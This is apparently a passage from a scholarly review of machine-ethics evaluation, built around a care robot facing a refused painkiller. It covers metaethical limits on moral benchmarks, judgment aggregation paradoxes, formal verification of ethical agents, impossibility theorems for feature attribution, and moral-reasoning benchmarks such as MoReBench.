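Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, there is a correct answer about the refused dose, but the panel that writes the answer key may not know it. The benchmark would be like a medical exam on a disease that doctors still argue about, where much of the key could be right but nobody could be sure which parts.

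Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some group. A benchmark would then have a different ground truth for each group. For example, residents and relatives in the elder-care study disagreed about persuasion. A relativist could write a separate answer key for each group, and a robot that tried to persuade the man might pass one and fail the other. Each result would be valid only by that group's standards, so neither would be a score for ethics in general.

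Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than reporting a fact. LaCroix and Luccioni discuss an early version of this view, emotivism, and conclude that if it is true, a benchmark could measure only agreement with people's attitudes. Later expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, argue that people can still sensibly call moral claims true and criticise one another's views as inconsistent or ill-informed. A tester who accepts this can mark a robot down for leaving a man in pain. Her answer key is a moral stance, and she can defend it as people defend any other.

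Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false, because there are no objective moral values. On their view, any answer key that marks an option as right would also be false, and a test could only record what people believe or what their conventions demand.

LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a moral benchmark doesn't need moral facts, since someone could train a program to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that the pictures exist and that people agree about what counts as a unicorn. But this seems to concede that agreement can be enough for accurate data, and people agree about some moral cases almost as firmly. LaCroix and Luccioni would say that the data then describe a convention and not ethics. That is a fair complaint about what testers call their benchmark, but it doesn't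 show that the benchmark is impossible.

### Testing compliance with a code

The argument has even less force against narrower tests. Suppose the assisted-living home has a written policy that a competent resident may refuse any medicine, but staff must notify the doctor within an hour if the refused medicine is on a list of critical drugs. Whether the robot followed this policy is a matter of record, so a realist, a relativist, an expressivist and an error theorist could all give it the same score.

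LaCroix and Luccioni accept that it might be possible to benchmark social conventions. They recommend that AI researchers talk about "values" instead of "ethics", because values obviously belong to someone, and researchers would then have to state which values they mean and whose. They are wary of ethics codes, which they think turn somebody's values into a moral standard. But a tester can check whether a robot complies with a code without claiming that the code is morally right.

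The robot could pass a compliance test while following a bad policy. And if the policy told it to notify the doctor whenever the harm would be "serious", the testers would have to decide what is serious, which would bring back the moral disagreement.

Still, the buyer would know what the score meant. LaCroix and Luccioni worry that a company whose car did well on Moral Machine data would advertise it as more ethical than its competitors, and that customers would trust it too much. The claim "followed the home's refusal policy in 97 cases out of 100" would be much less impressive in an advertisement, but a hospital could check it.

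### Why pooling people's answers doesn't settle it

If nobody knows the right answer, testers could ask many people and use the most common one. Delphi's developers did something like this with their model, which gives moral judgements. They trained it on a large collection of human judgements, then asked crowd-workers whether its answers were plausible and took the majority of three votes as correct. They described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning it captures what people think rather than prescribing what is right.

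Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reply in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a program can't give moral verdicts on new situations and remain merely descriptive, because calling something wrong is a claim about what people ought to do. Disagreement among the respondents is useful information in a survey, but a program that returns a single verdict discards it.

They compare the method with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the average guess was very close to the true weight. The ox could be weighed to check the average, but there is no comparable way to check an average of moral judgements, which can be terrible. Talat and colleagues point out that in some parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma, which a model trained on their judgements could inherit. Moral realists should worry about this too, because averaging cancels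 out mistakes that go in different directions but doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share.

The annotators behind several of Delphi's source datasets were mostly white and in the United States. Better sampling could fix that, but it wouldn't account for changes in moral views. Many Americans accepted slavery in the nineteenth century, and that changed partly because people argued against it. Talat and colleagues therefore think people need a right to contest moral verdicts. They use the phrase "populism without democracy" for building a model from existing judgements without giving people that right.

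Pooling can also go wrong when everyone involved is thoughtful and unprejudiced. Suppose three judges agree that the robot should notify the doctor if the man's refusal is uninformed and the harm would be serious, and that otherwise it should not. They disagree about the facts of his case:

| | Is the refusal uninformed? | Is the harm serious? | Should the robot notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
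| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the majority's answers conflict. The judges vote two to one that the refusal is uninformed and two to one that the harm is serious, so under the agreed rule the robot should notify. But they also vote two to one that it should not notify. A robot that notifies therefore passes if the testers take votes on the two premises and apply the rule, but fails if they take a vote on the conclusion. The judges' answers don't determine which of these results the testers should use as the answer key.

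Changing the voting system doesn't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved a general theorem about connected questions like these. No procedure will always produce a complete and consistent set of group answers if it does all of the following:

- accepts any combination of judges, as long as each judge is consistent;
- counts every judge equally;
- treats every question in the same way.

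Letting the premises decide, for example, avoids the inconsistency by breaking the last condition.

Testers can sometimes get round the theorem. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that the problem disappears if the judges can be put in a line so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. No ordering of A, B and C does this. If C thought that the refusal was informed and the harm was minor, however, the order A, B, C would work, and the majority would consistently hold that the refusal is uninformed, the harm is not serious and the robot should not notify. A real panel might line up like this, but testers can't rely on it.

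### Scoring reasonableness instead

Snoswell and colleagues suggest that testers give up on a single correct answer for most cases. They start from reasonable pluralism, an idea they take from the political philosopher John Rawls: on most complicated moral questions, reasonable people reach different verdicts. In a society like that, people don't insist that others share their views, but they do expect them to be reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues would expect the same of a machine. It should meet four conditions:

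- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range;
- it can justify them with adequate reasons;
- it is consistent across morally similar cases;
- when it makes mistakes, they are reasonable ones.

For the refused painkiller, the acceptable range might include waiting half an hour, reminding the man again and notifying the doctor, but it would exclude crushing the tablet into his dinner. The robot would have to give reasons such as his pain or his right to refuse, and those reasons would have to be what actually led to its choice. It would also have to treat a refusal at noon the same as one at ten in the evening. If it notified the doctor because it misheard "later" as "never", that might be a reasonable mistake, but notifying her because the room was dark would not be.

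The case for this standard is practical. Rawls thought that people who can't establish the moral truth should aim at cooperation, and Snoswell and colleagues argue that people can cooperate with a system that meets the four conditions. People can predict how such a system will respond to different reasons, and if its mistakes are reasonable, they can anticipate those mistakes and take precautions.

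None of the conditions is enough on its own. A robot that never notifies anyone is perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a robot behaves well. If the range is so wide that every robot stays inside it, it can't help a hospital choose which one to buy. The comparison would then depend on reasons, consistency and mistakes, which are harder to score than verdicts.

The philosophical problem remains. "Acceptable" is a moral word, and a list of acceptable answers is still an answer key, although it allows more answers. LaCroix and Luccioni could ask what makes the list correct. Snoswell and colleagues can answer that people who disagree have to live together whether or not there are moral facts. That seems a good enough reason to have a list, but it doesn't settle what should be on it.

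### Who sets the range

Snoswell and colleagues want the users or community that a system acts for to be able to steer it within the range. Someone has to draw the outer limits first, and it matters who does. If relatives and staff drew them, the limits would probably let the robot try quite hard to persuade the man, whereas the residents might want it to stop after he has said no. If the public drew them by majority vote, the range could include the prejudices that worry Talat and colleagues.

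The inconsistency in the table could also return if the people drawing the limits voted on each question separately. They could avoid it by keeping each judge's answers together. The robot would then pass if its answers matched all of A's, all of B's or all of C's. It would fail if it concluded that the refusal was uninformed, that the harm was serious and that it should not notify, even though a majority supports each of these answers. Somebody would still have to decide that A, B and C were all reasonable people to ask.

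No method of choosing the judges guarantees a good range, but the transparency and right to contest that Talat and colleagues demand would help. If the home published its range and the reasons for it, a resident could object that it allowed too much nagging, and the home could change it. Nobody can challenge or revise an average taken from thousands of anonymous crowd-workers in this way.

### Clear cases of wrongdoing

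There is some behaviour that no reasonable person would defend. A robot that doubles a resident's sedative to keep him quiet has done something wrong, and a benchmark can score it as wrong without a panel's judgement. Snoswell and colleagues exempt extreme cases from their doubts about ground truth, and "cake or death" is one such case.

In one sense the dispute covers these cases too. LaCroix and Luccioni use "murder is wrong" as an example of a claim whose status philosophers dispute, and error theorists think even this claim is false. But the disagreement is about what, if anything, could make the claim true, and hardly anyone on either side would want the robot with the sedatives in their parents' home.

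Agreement is an imperfect guide to which moral cases are clear, since slavery was once widely accepted. It can also hide a choice between theories. Kahane notes that almost everyone rejects killing one person to give his organs to five patients, yet critics of utilitarianism devised such cases because the theory seems to recommend the killing. Marking it as wrong in a benchmark therefore means choosing between moral theories, even if most people would approve of the choice.

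Clear cases are mainly useful for ruling systems out. Talat and colleagues point out that a seat belt protects people without any understanding of ethics. A hospital could similarly require a dispenser that can't release a double dose, and test whether it works. But two robots that never overdose or deceive anyone would both pass every clear case, even if one called the doctor after the first refusal and the other waited until the third.

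## What can be proved about ethical machines and explanation methods

Unlike a benchmark, a mathematical proof can cover every case of a certain kind. About a fifth of the entries in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey came with such a proof. Some researchers, including Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, prefer proofs to asking people what they think of a machine's answers. The best-known proofs about explanation methods show that no method of a certain type can do what people use it for.

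### How model checking works

Model checking is one successful form of formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. It needs a model of everything the system could do and a property written in logic. A program called a model checker searches every state the model can reach for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it reports how the system got there. If it finishes without finding any, the property holds for the model.

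Suppose the care robot's decision depends only on whether the patient is competent, whether he will soon be in pain and whether the doctor already knows. The model checker would run the decision program on all eight combinations of these facts to check that the robot never notifies a doctor who already knows.

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to machines in which a "rational agent" makes the high-level decisions and ordinary control software carries them out. The agent's program consists of explicit beliefs, goals and rules, so a model checker can follow its decisions. Its designers also give it an ethical policy, a list of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate them.

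*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) returns to an example from that work, in which an unmanned aircraft must make an emergency landing. The policy ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft might be able to land in a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road or an empty field. The researchers checked its choice for every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that it would use the road only if no empty field was available.

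The general result is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". An aircraft that mistakes a crowded field for an empty one could therefore land on people without contradicting the proof.

### A robot that follows Asimov's laws

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a decision program that ran on a real robot (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*). The robot had to keep a person, played by a second robot, away from a dangerous object. Its "ethical layer" simulated each task the robot might perform to predict the results, then picked the best one. If all the proposed tasks left the person too close to danger, the layer generated three more that might intercept the person in time.

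The layer's rules came from Isaac Asimov's fiction. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Bremner and colleagues chose these rules because they are simple and well known, but don't consider them a viable moral code.

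The program compares tasks by each law in order. It first compares how much danger each task leaves the person in, and considers the robot's orders only if there is no significant difference. If the tasks also rank equally on orders, it compares the danger to the robot, then breaks any remaining ties by walking distance or waiting time.

One of the properties that the researchers proved corresponds to the second law:

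□((B(current_plan(task1)) ∧ P(task2 ≺ro task1)) → P(task1 ≺hd task2))

The square means "always", B means that the robot believes something, and P means that its program has calculated something. The symbol ≺ro means "is better at achieving what the robot was ordered to do", and ≺hd means "is better at keeping the human from danger". In words, if the robot has chosen task 1 although task 2 would follow its orders better, then task 1 must keep the human safer. A designer could write a similar property for the care robot, so that it overrides a refusal only when doing so prevents more harm than accepting the refusal.

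The model checker fed the program every possible combination of comparison results. With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three tasks, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after excluding some combinations as unrealistic, and even then the model had 1,708,076 states and each property took 64 to 77 hours. This suggests that a care robot with six possible actions, such as the Andersons', would be hard to verify this way, although a more efficient method might do better.

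### Why the robot sometimes chose nothing

Bremner and colleagues also tried to prove that the robot would eventually choose one of its three tasks. The proof failed quickly because the model checker covered cases in which task 1 was better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task was best, so the program selected none. A real robot in this position might do nothing while someone walked into danger.

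Dennis notes in the slides *Evaluating Machine Ethics* that the researchers proved the property "only if relations are transitive". Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. The researchers also had to assume that two different tasks are never each better than the other.

These assumptions are reasonable for a robot that compares distances, since comparisons of distance can't form a cycle. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that the robot's preferences meet both conditions. The proofs assume that no two tasks have exactly the same distance or time, and the researchers leave removing this assumption to future work.

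Moral preferences can form a cycle when they are combined by majority vote. Suppose the care home asks three people to rank the robot's options. The first prefers waiting, then reminding, then notifying. The second prefers reminding, then notifying, then waiting. The third prefers notifying, then waiting, then reminding. By two votes to one, the group prefers waiting to reminding, reminding to notifying, and notifying to waiting. A robot that ranked its options by these votes would have no best action, because each option loses to another.

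The Andersons' learned principle could cause a related problem if a designer reused it to compare any two actions, rather than only notifying and not notifying. If action A prevents one degree more harm than action B and they are otherwise equal, A is preferable under the harm condition. But B is also preferable to A under the last condition, which allows an action to be one degree worse on harm. A model checker could find this contradiction without anyone deciding which action is right.

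### The house that would not evacuate

Proving that a machine follows its rules does not show that the rules are good. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish between properties that show the program implements its ethical theory correctly and properties that show the designers chose the right rules. Designers check the rules by describing a situation where they know what the machine should do and testing whether it does it.

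Some developers hope to avoid this by having the people affected approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher think this isn't enough. Their example is a smart home they helped program, which followed the principle of double effect, an idea from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. Among other things, the principle forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one.

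In the example, a fire breaks out after dark. The designers had given people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But people needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad consequence (the lights being on) was the means to a good one (people being safe). The principle ruled this out, so the house didn't evacuate anyone.

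The program had done what the theory required. Each rule looks sensible on its own, and a resident could easily have approved all of them. The researchers could not at first agree on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, which removes it from the chain that leads to safety. A care robot with the same principle could refuse to wake a resident for an urgent dose if its designers had given waking him a value of −1.

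A model checker can catch this mistake if someone uses it to check whether the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day. But someone has to think of that check and know the right answer, which is easier for a fire than for a refused painkiller.

A program's settings can also contain moral choices that are easy to miss. The Asimov robot treats two tasks as equally safe if both stay far enough from danger, and its designers decide how far is enough. If they set a high threshold for the robot's own safety, it becomes more likely to protect itself.

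### What the robot believes about the world

Bremner and colleagues aim to prove that a robot acts for the right reasons, given what it believes. They accept that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing. For example, even if the care robot has been verified, it will leave a patient in pain if a faulty sensor makes it believe that he has swallowed his tablet.

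In the researchers' own trials, the robot wrongly predicted how long movements would take, so it approached the person from the side instead of meeting them at the planned point. It still prevented the harm because it kept revising its plan, but the proof had not covered these revisions. When researchers checked an earlier system in a simplified world of 25 squares, they got very different probabilities from those in experiments.

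The model checker examined a Java version extracted automatically from the robot's Python code, so an error in the translation could also make the proof irrelevant. Bremner and colleagues recommend checking the Python code directly when full assurance is needed. They also describe monitors that detect, while the robot is running, when the world no longer fits the assumptions behind the proof.

### Machines that learn

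Formal verification suits programs with explicit rules. Dennis and Fisher think it also suits hybrid systems that learn rules and record them explicitly, which would include the Andersons' robot. For fully learned systems, they expect only probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions, and suggest formal verification may be beyond current abilities. Testing is then the main alternative, although it still helps to know which properties to test for.

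A developer could instead verify a layer around the learned model. In the design by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, planning or learning software can propose courses of action when something unexpected happens, and the verified agent chooses among them. A language model could similarly propose that the care robot remind the patient or notify the doctor, and a verified layer could reject any action that would break the home's policy.

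How much the proof helps depends on where the layer gets its facts. These may include whether the patient is competent and whether he said "later" or "never". If the language model infers them from the conversation, the layer will apply the policy correctly to those facts even when they are wrong. The proof would be more useful for rules that depend on simple measurements, such as the number of tablets released since midnight.

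Values can also change. Dennis and Fisher imagine a machine that learns its users' priorities, writes them down as explicit rules, and rechecks itself against standard scenarios. It would warn if its users' preferences conflicted with standard ethics.

### Properties for comparing different machines

Most of these properties are specific to one machine, so they can't be used to tell which of two machines is better. Mermet's approach in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* is more general. He derives formal properties that an agent has to satisfy from conflicting moral rules and an ethical rule for deciding which should take priority. A hospital could then check two robots against the same rule, if both robots' programs can be verified.

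Dennis also suggests testing for "fanaticism" under moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which moral theory is right. A machine could handle this uncertainty by weighting each theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. The machine is fanatical if a very unlikely theory still determines its decisions because the stakes are enormous under that theory.

Suppose the care robot is 99% confident in a theory that assigns a penalty of 10 to overriding a refusal and 0 to a missed dose. It gives the remaining 1% to a theory that assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a missed dose and 0 to overriding. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for accepting a refusal and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for overriding it. To minimize the expected penalty, the robot will override every refusal, although it is nearly certain that this is wrong.

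A tester could require that no moral theory with a probability below, say, 5% ever reverses a verdict that all the others agree on. This test would work for machines with very different moral theories. But using the test and setting the limit at 5% would be moral choices that someone had to defend, because it can be sensible to take precautions against a small chance of something terrible.

### Two axioms for explanations

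Explanation methods also have formal properties. Two common feature attribution methods are SHAP and Integrated Gradients. SHAP averages the effect of a feature over many combinations of the other features. Integrated Gradients adds up how steeply the output changes along a path from a baseline to the actual input. A baseline is a reference input, or a collection of them, such as a blank patient record or all the training records.

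Both methods satisfy two axioms, which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define as follows:

- **Completeness.** The attributions of all the features add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

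Completeness is attractive because it accounts for the whole output. If the robot's network gives "notify" a score of 0.9 for this patient and an average score of 0.2 across the baseline, the bars in the daughter's chart add up to the difference, 0.7.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the baseline can't be dropped. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature matters, so every attribution should be 0. But without a baseline, the attributions would have to add up to 5. Someone therefore has to choose what to compare the patient with, and the chart may depend on that choice.

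### Why the attributions can mislead

Someone who sees a large positive attribution for a feature might conclude that increasing the feature would increase the output. A model with a single feature shows why this doesn't follow. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
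| g(x) = 3x − 2x² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| h(x) = x − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The attribution is therefore 1 for both f and g, but a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. For h the attribution is 0, although the output changes when x does.

The attribution of 1 correctly describes how far the output has moved from the baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to predict what a small change would do. As an example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a team that studied clinical trials and took attributions near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

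The three models illustrate the problem but don't prove that it is general. The theorem considers one feature of one input, and a window around the feature's current value. A user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has inside the window, such as whether its output rises or falls. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear.
- The feature can vary continuously over an interval that extends beyond the window, and the baseline gives some probability to values in that interval but outside the window.
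- The possible models include all those that show either behaviour inside the window and consist of two linear pieces outside it.
- The user relies only on the attribution.

The result is then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the question is whether the output rises or falls, specificity is the user's chance of correctly answering "rises" for the least favourable rising model. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering "falls" for the least favourable falling model. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

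The proof works by changing the model outside the window. These changes can give the feature any attribution without affecting the model's behavior inside. A model that rises inside the window and one that falls there can therefore have the same attribution, and nobody who sees only that number can tell them apart.

Networks with moderately complex structures meet the condition on models. Linear models don't, and the usual methods describe their behaviour correctly.

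The theorem concerns worst cases, which ordinary training might never produce. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is random. Under certain conditions on the baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments with trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also performed close to guessing in most tests.

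### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether the care robot reacts to darkness, a tester could give its network the same refusal at many light levels and see whether the "notify" score changes.

They prove that this works if there is a limit L on how fast the output can change. Suppose the tester wants to detect a change of at least ε when a feature varies within a range δ. With n random trials, the test never reports an effect that isn't there, and its chance of detecting a real one is at least:

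1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, five trials give a chance of about 92%. But the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features need roughly 20,000 trials for a chance of over 90%. A computer can often run that many trials, but not enough to cover every pixel in a camera image.

The gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at the current input, takes less computation and reliably shows whether a small enough change in a feature matters. It would correctly show that g falls at 1. It is little help in judging larger changes, such as the difference between noon and night.

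Testers can use repeated trials to find out whether a factor such as darkness matters, but only if they think to vary it. An attribution chart could still help them find factors that might matter, as long as they then test them directly.

### Features that go together

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds that Bilodeau and colleagues' result depends on complicated models. It presents a result it considers bleaker, that attributions to individual features can fail even for very simple functions if the features in one group are correlated. The paper proposes scoring the whole group instead. For the care robot, "evening" and "dark" could share one score, from which the daughter would learn that night matters but not whether the robot uses the clock or the light sensor.

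*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about rankings. Suppose two networks learn from the same ward records and are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on the clock and the other mainly on the light sensor. A faithful ranking puts each network's main feature first, so it differs between the two networks, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it doesn't leave the two features tied. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many trained networks and accepting ties between such features.

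The proof comes with a version in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a logical error is unlikely. But the computer can't check whether the definitions match what people need. For example, a hospital that has bought one network needs an explanation of that network, and may not care whether the ranking would change if someone trained a different one.

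## Testing moral judgement on written cases

Nobody can yet prove much about how a care robot will behave if a language model makes its decisions, so researchers mostly test such models on written cases. Depending on the test, a score of 85 may mean that the model usually agrees with the majority, that its answers resemble a population's, or that it mentions most of the points an ethicist would want to see. The order of the options may also have affected the score.

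### How to build a question set

A team that wants a test item about the refused painkiller could write the case itself, adapt one from a psychology questionnaire, collect a real one from a nurse or a web forum, or have a language model produce hundreds. It could then compare the answers with its own verdict, the most common answer among a hundred crowd-workers, the percentage of those workers who gave each answer, or a list of points that a good answer should contain. Some teams make no such comparison and only record which option the model chooses.

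The model might have to say whether it agrees that the robot acted acceptably, rate the action on a scale, choose between two actions, or write a paragraph. A simple program can score the first three formats, but they reveal little about the model's reasons. Paragraphs reveal more, but someone has to grade them.

*LLM Ethics Benchmark* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses material designed for people. It combines the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with questions from the World Values Survey and some classic dilemmas. The team turns each item into a standard prompt that asks for a numerical rating and a reason. A program extracts both so that the team can compare the ratings with human answers.

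Moral questionnaires that work for people may not work for language models. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of this research, describes a test of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete cases. Within each questionnaire, the models' answers were about as consistent as people's. But the values a model endorsed explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in its verdicts on the cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Knowing that a model rated fairness highly would therefore help very little in predicting how it would judge an unfair act.

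### What the question sets claim to measure

Early question sets treated moral judgement as sorting cases into right and wrong. In ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, a model gets a point when its verdict matches the label. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) groups ETHICS with Moral Stories, another set that tests judgement on short narratives. Delphi, a model trained on crowd-workers' judgements, went further by giving verdicts on situations its users made up.

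Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object in *Discerning What Matters* (2026) that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They also cite a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, which found that models could beat people on ethics datasets while making moral errors that people rarely make. In that study, rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

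Later sets of cases mostly measure something other than whether a verdict is correct. Dennis and colleagues describe five of them, which appear below along with MoReBench, from 2025.

| Question set | Cases | What the model does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralBench | Two questionnaires about moral foundations | Agrees or disagrees, or picks the better of two statements | Similarity to human answers |
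| Greatest Good Benchmark | A questionnaire about utilitarianism | Rates statements | Utilitarian leanings, compared with people's |
| DailyDilemmas | 1,360 everyday dilemmas, created with GPT-4 | Chooses between two actions | Which values the model favours |
| UniMoral | Dilemmas from psychology and social media, in six languages | Predicts actions, classifies principles, identifies factors, describes consequences | Match with human annotations |
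| Morables | 709 fables and short stories | Picks the moral of the story | Ability to infer a moral |
| MoReBench | 1,000 dilemmas | Writes out its reasoning | How many of the experts' criteria it meets |

Morables comes closest to having correct answers, because each story has a traditional moral. But it partly tests reading comprehension, and a model that identifies a warning against flattery could still flatter its user.

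The Greatest Good Benchmark separates impartial concern for everyone's welfare from willingness to harm some people to help others. Kahane had criticized earlier research for treating the two as one. Many models give answers that strongly support the first attitude and reject the second. This combination doesn't fully match the views of ordinary people or any standard philosophical position, and the benchmark doesn't assess whether it is a good one.

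DailyDilemmas labels each action with values from a list of 301. In the refused-dose case, waiting might be labelled "autonomy" and notifying the doctor "care". After a model has made enough choices, a tester can see which values it tends to put first. DailyDilemmas also reports that written instructions did little to change a model's priorities, so adding a sentence to the prompt may not be enough for a care home that wants its model to respect refusals.

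UniMoral lets a tester see whether a model predicted the right action but named the wrong factor, for example by attributing the robot's decision to the hour instead of the pain. It covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, which is unusual, although some of the material depends on automatic translation.

How well a model performs can depend on the answer format, even within one question set. MINT Lab reports that models that did well at agreeing or disagreeing with MoralBench's statements often struggled to choose between two of them.

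### One item, three scores

Suppose an item describes a robot that accepts a competent man's refusal of a painkiller and doesn't notify the doctor. Of 100 people, 60 call this acceptable and 40 unacceptable. System X outputs "acceptable" in every run, while System Y outputs "acceptable" in 60% of runs and "unacceptable" in the rest.

| Scoring rule | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 100 | 60 |
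| Match with the human split (100 minus the gap in percentage points) | 60 | 100 |
| Answers within an acceptable range that includes both verdicts | 100 | 100 |

X is more human-like under the first rule, Y is more human-like under the second, and they tie under the third, so a company could truthfully advertise either system as the more human-like.

The second rule suits a system meant to represent public opinion, but it rewards inconsistency in a robot. The human split comes from different people who may each have a settled view, whereas Y's split comes from chance within one system. Y has only a 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% chance of giving the same verdict twice, so two residents in the same position could easily get different treatment. A system that always said "acceptable, though about four people in ten disagree" would convey the same information about people while keeping its verdict consistent.

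The third rule separates systems only if the test also includes items with answers outside the range, such as hiding the tablet in the man's food.

Real models sometimes resemble X. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models cases based on the Moral Machine, the online game about driverless cars. They measured how much each attribute of a potential victim changed the probability of being spared. Being human rather than a pet raised the probability by about 0.6 in people's answers and by more than 0.9 in GPT-4's. A test that used majority labels would reward GPT-4 for this. Ahmad and Takemoto measured the distance from human preferences instead, so the exaggeration counted against it.

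### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) grades answers to moral dilemmas against weighted criteria rather than a correct verdict. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma and 23,018 in all. Weights range from +3 for a critically important point to −3 for something that would badly damage an answer. A second expert reviewed each list of criteria.

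A short list for the refused painkiller might look like this:

- recognises that a competent adult may refuse medicine (+3);
- considers how soon the pain will start (+2);
- suggests asking the man why he refused (+1);
- recommends hiding the tablet in his food (−3).

An answer earns a criterion's weight by including a good point or leaving out a bad one. The weights here add up to 9, ignoring their signs. An answer that defends the man's right to refuse, suggests asking him why and doesn't propose hiding the tablet, but ignores the timing, earns 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or 78 out of 100. An empty answer would get 33 because it doesn't propose hiding the tablet either. In the real benchmark, negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the weight, so an empty answer would get about 10.

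The developers checked their method by having experts write poor, medium and good answers to 30 dilemmas. The three groups' scores differed significantly. Good answers that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. This suggests that the criteria don't favour one verdict, which is encouraging for anyone who accepts reasonable pluralism. The scores also suggest that full marks are an unrealistic target, at least for an answer of about 500 words.

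The language model GPT-oss-120b grades the answers. GPT-5 matched human graders slightly better, but the developers chose GPT-oss-120b because it cost $1.91 instead of $156.12 for the same set of answers.

For the 2025 results, the developers graded "thinking traces", the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Every model satisfied between 72% and 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. Qwen3-235B satisfied 65% of the criteria for integrating conflicting considerations logically, GPT-5 satisfied 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 27%.

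Gemini's result may be weak evidence of how well it reasons about morality. Companies with closed models tend to release only summaries of the traces, and the developers admit that these are not strictly comparable with full traces. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored open-ended answers to the same public dilemmas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 13 models.

### How much the wording of the criteria matters

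Zhu and Lazar argue that the original criteria made all the models look worse than they are. According to the benchmark's own instructions, each criterion should cover one point and shouldn't depend on one particular line of argument. Many criteria broke these rules, for instance by requiring an answer to identify a consideration and also explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and propose more general wording where needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. Together they altered 44% of the criteria, with these effects on the scores:

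| Model | Original criteria | Reworded criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Mean of all 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

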